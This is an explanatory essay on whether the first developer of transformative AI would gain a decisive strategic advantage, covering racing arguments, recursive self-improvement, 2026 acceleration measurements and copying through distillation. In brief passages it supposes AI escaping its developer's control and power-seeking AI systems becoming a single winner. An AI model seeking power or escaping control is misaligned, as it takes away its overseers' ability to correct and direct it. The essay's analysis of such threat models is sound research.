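# Would the first developer of transformative AI gain a decisive advantage?

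## What the winner-take-all premise claims

The winner-take-all premise is the claim that the first developer of transformative AI, whether a company or a country, would gain nearly all the value at stake. The premise supports the familiar argument that if coming second is worth almost nothing, a company or government should put being first above most other goals, including caution.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) breaks the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) into four assumptions. The first is that someone can soon build AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field. The second is that whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive advantage over them. The third is that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage. The fourth is that some other actor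 is already racing or is likely to. The case for racing depends heavily on the second assumption, which is the winner-take-all premise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that nobody talks about a GDP race, because a race needs a finish line. If AI brings large benefits but no decisive advantage, the countries behind the leader may still catch up, and together they can keep it from dominating them.

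### Transformative AI and decisive strategic advantage

Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy and the balance of power as much as the Industrial Revolution did, mainly by doing most cognitive work, including research. The term owes its currency to Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added three more concrete descriptions, any one of which would do:

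- AI that could perform every necessary function of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, as they stood in 2016, at roughly the cost of human labour.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition directly.

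*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that such examples still leave unclear what change on the scale of the industrial revolution would amount to.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be broader than AGI or superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks). A system that only sped up science could qualify, so AI can transform the world without giving anyone control of it. The Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few advanced nations, but there were always several of them and they kept one another in check. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo concedes this in an essay that otherwise defends the possibility of a single winner.

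The stronger outcome is called a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defined it as technological and other advantages large enough for their holder "to achieve complete world domination". That is a very high bar. Mateusz points out that the United States was much more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to secure the political outcomes it wanted.

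Whether a technology gives a decisive advantage depends on the period, according to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The entry also notes that an actor can be able to wreck the world without being able to rule it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, adds a condition about willingness. Under its definition, an actor has the advantage only if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology, could keep developing its own, and could plausibly bring itself to act. For example, a weapon that killed nearly everyone might satisfy a terrorist group but be useless to a democracy.

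### Three kinds of winner

People who speak of "winning" at AI may have any of three outcomes in mind.

A firm may dominate a market, collecting most of the revenue and profit, as some software companies have. Its competitors survive or move into other businesses, and the state can still tax and regulate it.

One country may gain a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by the American policy research organisation RAND, calls this a decisive economic advantage and contrasts it with an ordinary first-mover gain, which erodes as rivals invest and imitate.

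A power may become able to disarm its rivals, including their nuclear forces, while suffering only losses it is willing to accept. Only this outcome clearly meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage, although a large enough economic advantage might eventually lead to it.

Evidence for one of these outcomes is weak evidence for the others. A company can hold most of a market without having any military power, and a country can grow faster than its neighbours for decades while they remain able to retaliate against an attack. The timescales also differ. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner says it could take up to a decade for the leaders' GDP to far exceed everyone else's. He thinks a lead of a few months could be enough for military superiority if AI progress becomes explosive.

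### A lead and a capability gap

A lead is the number of months a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader does. A capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's on the same date. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's systems 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower's.

If capability doubles every six months and the leader is three months ahead, the leader is 2^(3/6), or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower. When the leader's capability is 100, the follower's is about 71. Six months later, they are at 200 and 141. The follower is still three months behind, and the ratio is unchanged. A steady lead in time during steady exponential growth therefore gives a constant ratio of capabilities, even if that growth is fast.

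With the lead held fixed, faster progress widens the gap. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same three-month lead would be worth a factor of eight. Kokotajlo (2019) bases his argument on this effect in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, one nation could have taken over the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. If AI makes change ten to a hundred times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between about four months and three years would count for as much as those 30 years did. He puts the chance that a single project gets into such a position at 30 per cent or more, even if progress is continuous. The figure deserves limited weight, since he calls this an argument by analogy and says he is no historian.

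There is a further question of whether the gap is even the right thing to look at. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that supporters of racing picture some threshold, a capability level N at which AI overpowers anyone still at level N−1. If such a threshold exists, a lead of weeks might settle the matter. But the advantage may instead depend on distance, so that level 30 beats level 15 and does not beat level 29. The leader would then need a large gap, and at ordinary rates of progress a large gap takes a long lead: with capability doubling every six months, a tenfold gap requires about 20 months. (No agreed unit of capability exists, so "tenfold" means only as much as the measure behind it.)

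### The chain of conditions

For the first developer to take nearly everything, five things have to be true.

1. The lead persists or grows. It shrinks if each further advance costs the leader more than it costs a follower to catch up. It could grow through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.
2. Rivals fail to copy the leader in time. They can hire its staff, read its publications, train their own models on the outputs of its models, or steal the models outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the major laboratories will soon be secure against theft by a determined state.
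3. The lead turns into power before it closes. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes this a matter of having a "theory of victory", an account of how better AI becomes profit or military success. Without one, a developer may end up with more impressive systems and little else.
4. The developer controls both the AI and the proceeds. It loses the prize if the AI escapes its control, and a company loses much of it if its government steps in.
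5. The dominance lasts. A winner that cannot stop others from building comparable systems a few years later was early, and no more than that.

Several of these conditions depend on timing. According to *The polarity problem*, a single winner is likely among AI systems that seek power for themselves if the first system gathers power quickly compared with the delay before the second appears. The same comparison applies to companies and states. A six-month lead is ample if turning it into power takes six weeks, but worth little if that requires five years of building factories.

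An argument for racing that rests on the premise fails if any one of the five conditions fails. Even a supporter who gives each condition an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, is left with about a 33 per cent chance (0.8^5) that all five hold. At 90 per cent each, the chance is about 59 per cent.

Those numbers are illustrations, and they can mislead in two ways. First, the conditions are not independent. A sudden acceleration in AI research would widen the gap, leave rivals less time to copy and probably speed up conversion, so someone who expects this can reasonably assign high odds to all three conditions. It would also make the AI harder to control, which would make a decisive advantage less likely. Second, a one-in-three chance that a rival comes to dominate the world is still a very large risk. If any condition fails, first place is not worth everything, but it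 may still be worth a lot.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the stakes with a table of payoffs for two rivals, in which only the order of the numbers matters. On the view they criticise, racing alone scores 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back while the other side races 0. Racing therefore scores higher whatever the rival does. Because they doubt the decisive advantage, they cut the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. Racing then scores no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but holding back is still the worst result if the rival races. This is why so much of the policy dispute depends on what the other side intends.

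### Where the idea came from, and who holds it

The idea is older than Bostrom's term. In pimpale's account, it begins with the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing still more intelligent machines, and that repeated rounds of improvement would leave humans far behind. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge spread the idea in the 1990s and influenced both Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety. In 2005 Bostrom described a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom's 2014 book linked the two ideas by proposing that a decisive strategic advantage would let the first project form a singleton.

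The AI researcher Paul Christiano soon disagreed with part of Bostrom's argument, in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from an online reading group on the book. He agreed that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay was a reply to people who cited Christiano for the view that gradual progress rules out a single winner.

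Aschenbrenner brought the argument from AI forecasting into national policy. He makes the strongest claim in wide circulation, that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", probably enough to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before it could use them. The heads of some AI laboratories hold milder versions. Mateusz notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written of a coalition of democracies gaining "robust military superiority", and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that both Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI link a more democratic world to democracies developing advanced AI first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang also warn that destabilising advances could "rupture the balance of power", but they propose deterrence in response.

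Believing that the prize is huge also doesn't commit anyone to racing for it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo wrote with five others, notes that racing ended in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power in their earlier scenario. It recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, publishing all AI research and letting dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. In effect, governments would deliberately keep any one developer from gaining a decisive advantage.

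Critics doubt different steps of the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether anyone can get far enough ahead, given theft and sabotage, and whether the winner would stay in control of what it had built. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, and they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They argue against the belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and do not discuss first movers as such. If they are right, though, the leader's advantage would be weakened both by copying and by the slow process of turning capabilities into power. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that national security circles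 are preparing for a short race to AGI, when the contest will be a long one to spread AI through the economy.

A RAND strategy paper, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, lists decisive strategic advantage as one of five main uncertainties facing the United States. If such an advantage is attainable and the country can keep it, going it alone may be sensible. If proliferation or something else makes it unattainable, no single actor can use AI to dictate terms to the rest.

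## How AI that improves AI could widen a lead

A fixed lead in time gives the leader a growing advantage only if progress speeds up. The usual reason to expect a speed-up is recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. The first developer to start this loop would also be the first to reach the rapid progress it produces.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a developer has a fixed number of chips and an AI system that does AI research about as well as its own staff.

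1. The developer runs many copies of the system as researchers.
2. The copies improve the software, meaning the algorithms, the training data and the code. One discovery might let a model reach the same ability with half the compute.
3. The developer puts the improved system to work at once. The same chips now run twice as many researchers, or the same number of abler ones.
4. The larger workforce looks for the next improvement.

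Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems reach expert level, the compute a single frontier developer has today could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas the companies now employ thousands. Older technologies have also aided their own development, as when better chips run better chip-design tools, but the share of the work that AI would do may be new. The feedback loop could also run much faster than one that depends on new hardware, because no step has to wait for a new factory. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the possible result an "intelligence explosion", in which years of advances take months or less.

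### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Adding researchers doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. The loop of AI improving AI accelerates only if each doubling of research input more than doubles software quality.

To make this exact, let A stand for the quality of the software and R for research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

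rate of improvement in A = R^λ × A^(1−β)

If extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. A positive β means each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The return to research, r, is λ/β, so when research effort R grows steadily, each doubling of R brings r doublings of A.

Once AI does all the research, doubling A also doubles R on a fixed stock of chips. If r is above 1, the additional researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and growth becomes superexponential. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential, and if r is below 1, it slows down. Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling takes six months. With r = 1.5, the next two doublings take about 4.8 and 3.8 months, and all later doublings would occur within about 29 months of the start. With r = 0.7, the next two take about 8.1 and 10.9 months.

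In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at how quickly past research effort had improved AI algorithms and concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. Chan and colleagues cite later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

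These estimates rest on thin data, and the studies overlap. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden, acknowledges that both it and the earlier paper draw heavily on one set of 2024 estimates. Applying the estimates to an automated workforce on fixed chips is also a large extrapolation, because they are based on the record of human researchers, who had more compute each year.

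An r above 1 describes a future in which AI does all the research. Today it does only some, so Cunningham and colleagues, economists whose lead author works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. On that estimate the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though they see signs that it is getting stronger. r could still be above 1 once AI does all the research, because the loop strengthens as AI takes over more of the work.

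### A three-month lead on a curve that turns vertical

Two developers might also be on a superexponential curve, such as a hyperbola, with the follower three months behind. If the leader has m months left before its curve turns vertical, its capability is proportional to 1/m. The follower has m + 3 months left, so its capability is proportional to 1/(m + 3). The leader is therefore (m + 3)/m, or 1 + 3/m, times as capable as the follower.

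| Time left before the leader's curve turns vertical | Leader's capability divided by the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 4 |
| 1 week | about 14 |

The lead is three months in every row, but the capability gap grows. With steady exponential growth and a six-month doubling time, the leader would have been about 1.4 times as capable as the follower throughout. A year before the end, the gap is smaller than that in the accelerating case, so a small measured gap doesn't show that the gap will stay small.

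The simple formula may even understate the effect. In the Jones model the ratio is 1 + 3/m raised to the power 1/(λ − β). If λ is 1 and r is 1.5, that power is three, and one month before the end the leader's software is 64 times as good as the follower's. (Software that is 64 times as efficient need not be 64 times as useful.)

In another respect the example favours the leader, because it assumes that the follower copies nothing. But it gives both developers the same curve. If the leader had more chips, its curve would be steeper and its lead could grow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this kind of loop can operate through a single company's finances, as better models bring in revenue that buys more chips and data.

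### What a ceiling does to the gap

Software can't improve forever on a given set of chips, because the chips can only do so much however good the software is. Davidson and Houlden include this limit in their model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The model's outcome depends on how much full automation speeds up research at the start, on r, and on how far software still is from its effective limits.

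Suppose, in the same example, that the leader's capability is 1 when its curve is a year from turning vertical, and that software can't raise anyone's capability above a ceiling of 48. The leader reaches the ceiling about a week before its curve would have turned vertical. The follower is then at 3.7, so the leader is 13 times as capable. The leader stops there while the follower keeps improving, so the ratio falls to 9 after one month and 5 after two. After three months the follower also reaches 48, and the ratio is 1.

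If the ceiling were ten times higher, the ratio would peak at about 121, but the follower would still reach the ceiling three months after the leader and close the gap. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those three months to do something with a lasting effect, such as building better hardware or stopping the follower from catching up.

### What could slow the loop

AI research needs compute as well as labour, because researchers test most ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing that compute would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

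It is unclear whether extra labour can make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, which would let the loop of AI improving AI continue. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest models, compute may hold it back however many researchers there are. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. If compute is the bottleneck, the advantage goes to the developer with the most chips, which may not be the first to automate its research.

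Some tasks may also resist automation. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training method, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred. The total falls only to 50.5 per cent of what it was, so efficiency doesn't quite double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven automation to produce "growth spurts" that stall unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Some components are also close to their limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

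More copies of a model won't necessarily remove a bottleneck in research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, so doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another. Its model separates gains in efficiency, which let AI do more research with the same compute, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. A developer could have far more AI labor than it could use while it waited for AI that could do more of the remaining tasks.

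Ideas also get harder to find. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress takes far more research labour than it once did. The return r already reflects this, but only at the rate seen in the past. If r fell below 1 as the easier discoveries ran out, an acceleration that had begun would fade.

Finally, large training runs can take three months or more. In the simple hyperbola, the leader's capability more than quadruples between one month and one week before the end, which is too fast for any developer to achieve by training new models from scratch. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms would also shorten training runs and experiments, and Chan and colleagues add that developers can keep improving a model after its main training. Neither paper establishes how much these workarounds would help.

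The leader would usually hit these obstacles first, so the follower could catch up while the leader was stuck. If a bottleneck held up the leader for six months, a follower three months behind would reach the same point, unless the leader had found a workaround it could keep to itself.

### Lambert's and Naam's objections

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) agrees that models are becoming central to AI development but doubts that this leads to runaway improvement. He thinks a runaway loop has to be closed, so that models keep producing better models, and that it has to amplify itself and keep running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions. As a developer applies more agents and compute to a problem, more work is lost and repeated, and he thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

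Lambert's main example is that the research that can be automated is too narrow. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's test loss, but a model that scores better isn't always more useful. The best human researchers make many ideas work together, and Lambert thinks over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last one to three per cent of performance. He also sees two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating as an oligopoly. If he is right about both, a few companies could stay well ahead of everyone else without any one of them gaining a large lead over the others.

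In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that each further advance takes exponentially more resources, so developers may need better AI merely to keep up the present pace. His chart of the loop's strength uses a model from the Elasticity Institute, which Cunningham and colleagues belong to. Yet their own figures of 9 and 15 per cent imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times as strong. The estimates are so far apart that neither deserves much confidence.

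Later evidence has weakened part of the sceptics' case. Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but in November METR published evidence of one at Anthropic. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) reasons that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, which METR attributes mostly to AI, although training compute grew no faster than before. This counts against the extreme view that extra research labour hardly helps without faster growth in compute. It doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson considers such bottlenecks "still very plausible" and says the question could go either way.

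Chan and colleagues partly answer Lambert's point about friction. They cite modelling in which hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent an explosion as long as automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware. They concede that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because AI is improving so fast anyway. But it does matter for the winner-take-all premise, since a fixed lead becomes worth more only if progress accelerates.

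### The measurements of 2026

The most direct evidence is the growing share of AI companies' own work that AI does. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished unaided rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026).

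These measures of labour don't show how much faster the models improve, because the new code may be less important than the old, or another part of the work may limit progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring progress itself. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. AI was not yet making major contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

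The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the conclusion.

OpenAI published a longer record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the company's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards this ability to predict as the source of most of what models can do. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. The lines show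 loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

That does not mean OpenAI's research became seven times as fast, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved greatly by other means. The slow early trend therefore understates progress in those years and exaggerates the contrast with 2026.

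The timing also has a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, much of the sudden drop came from that accumulated research, and the steep trend need not continue. In December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR itself tried to explain why OpenAI's loss had broken its trend while two broader capability indices had not.

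### One laboratory or all of them

Most of these figures compare a laboratory with its own past, so they can show that it has sped up but not that it is pulling away from its rivals. Loss is especially hard to compare across companies, because each divides text into units differently and tests on different data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes the company's own loss curve, which falls over time as OpenAI's does.

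METR's estimate of the acceleration drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

In a LessWrong comment posted after METR's report, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compares the histories of OpenAI and Anthropic, each of which sped up once. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and it took the lead. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and it caught up and then took the lead itself. On this account, Anthropic's acceleration may be largely the same advance in reinforcement learning, a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds an acceleration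 around the time reasoning models arrived, though one of its four measures shows none. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI now accounts for most of the speed-up.

If nostalgebraist is right, the leader in the public record accelerated first and was then overtaken, which is weak evidence for a runaway lead. But that record omits unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when the data include its unreleased models. Outsiders who compare only released models could miss the early stages of a widening gap.

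## How followers copy a leader

AI that improves AI could widen a lead, but followers can narrow it by copying. They can learn from published papers, from knowing that something works, and from the outputs of models on sale. They can also download open-weight models, hire the leader's staff or steal its work, and they may make the same discoveries independently. A leader can limit what followers learn from papers and outputs by publishing and selling less, but it has much less control over theft, departing staff and independent discovery.

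### Why imitation is cheaper than discovery

A leader pays for the ideas that fail as well as the ones that work. If it tests 20 ideas at $5 million each and one succeeds, the discovery costs $100 million. A follower that knows which idea succeeded can reproduce the result for $5 million.

Copying can save a follower a lot of compute, because most AI research compute goes on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of about 90 per cent for OpenAI. At that share, a follower that could skip every experiment would need only about a tenth of the leader's research compute. In practice, followers save less because they rarely learn every detail of the leader's method and still have to make it work with their own data and chips.

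### Papers, and the knowledge that something works

Competitors can use a published method for free as soon as the paper appears. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) traces every large language model back to attention, a mechanism that Google researchers published in 2017. A developer can prevent this kind of copying by keeping its methods secret, but competitors can still learn what is possible from any product it sells.

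In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The company published charts showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but it did not explain how it had trained the model, and it hid the raw reasoning from users. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked and roughly what it involved.

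The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later. According to DeepSeek's paper, its researchers first trained an existing model on problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer could check the answers. They rewarded correct answers but did not prescribe how the model should reason. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. They then added worked examples and further training to produce R1, which scored 79.8 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024.

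DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million for the underlying model, V3, covers the final training run but leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it is a poor guide to what catching up cost.

R1's development also involved more than learning from example. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, though some web pages in V3's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

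### Distillation from a model on sale

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a stronger model and uses the responses to train its own. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, distinguishes four uses of the stronger model:

- It writes new training data, such as coding tasks and their solutions.
- It reveals its step-by-step reasoning for the weaker model to imitate.
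- It removes errors and duplicates from training data that the follower already has.
- It grades the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A program can check simple sums, but judging whether a model has correctly rewritten a large body of code takes a very capable grader.

DeepSeek's own experiments show that this can be much cheaper than learning from scratch. Its researchers trained an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters separately in two ways. It scored 47.0 per cent on the mathematics competition after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6 per cent after training on only about 800,000 examples generated with R1.

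Followers can also move quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic released a new model while the Chinese company MiniMax was extracting data from an older one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China. Chinese developers get access through resellers that run thousands of accounts under false identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gives the volume for five of them.

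| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek's daily rate was higher than Moonshot's. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers and kept the exchanges for training.

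The benefit of these exchanges is harder to establish. In an earlier disclosure, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together, which Nathan Lambert estimated at 150 to 400 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. If the three companies had equal shares, each would have about 8 to 21 times as many tokens as DeepSeek used for R1. But many of those tokens may have been repetitive or useless for training.

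### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematically extracting capabilities from American models since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure excluded the cost of distilled data. They alleged only that the Chinese state was probably aware of the campaigns.

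None of the six companies answered requests for comment. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry had responded similarly to an accusation against Moonshot in July. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* observes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that everyone distils.

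In the July dispute, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling models including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. The most specific rebuttal came from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who said Fable 5 had gone on sale only two weeks before K3 came out, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). That is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs, but it does not rule out using Fable in the last stages of training, or using older Claude models for longer. Other experts said that the officials had given no evidence and that a model's outputs have no copyright protection.

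OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of widespread distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Some analysts credit efficiency instead. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had found ways to cut the calculations needed for attention by a factor of ten. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 10 billion comparisons. Comparing each token with only the 10,000 most relevant ones reduces this to 1 billion.

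Both explanations can be true. The detail in Anthropic's account makes large-scale extraction likely, even though Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and most of the evidence comes from its own records. But extraction on that scale doesn't show that distillation caused most of the catching up. CNAS, which regards distillation as a serious threat, concedes that measuring its effect would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. It also notes that Chinese models do better on technical benchmarks than on abstract ones. Distillation could produce that pattern, but so could a decision to spend scarce resources on commercially useful skills.

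### How far a seller can prevent distillation

A developer can ban suspicious accounts, check identities and hide its models' reasoning. In October 2026 Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99 per cent. The data measured were tokens of reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

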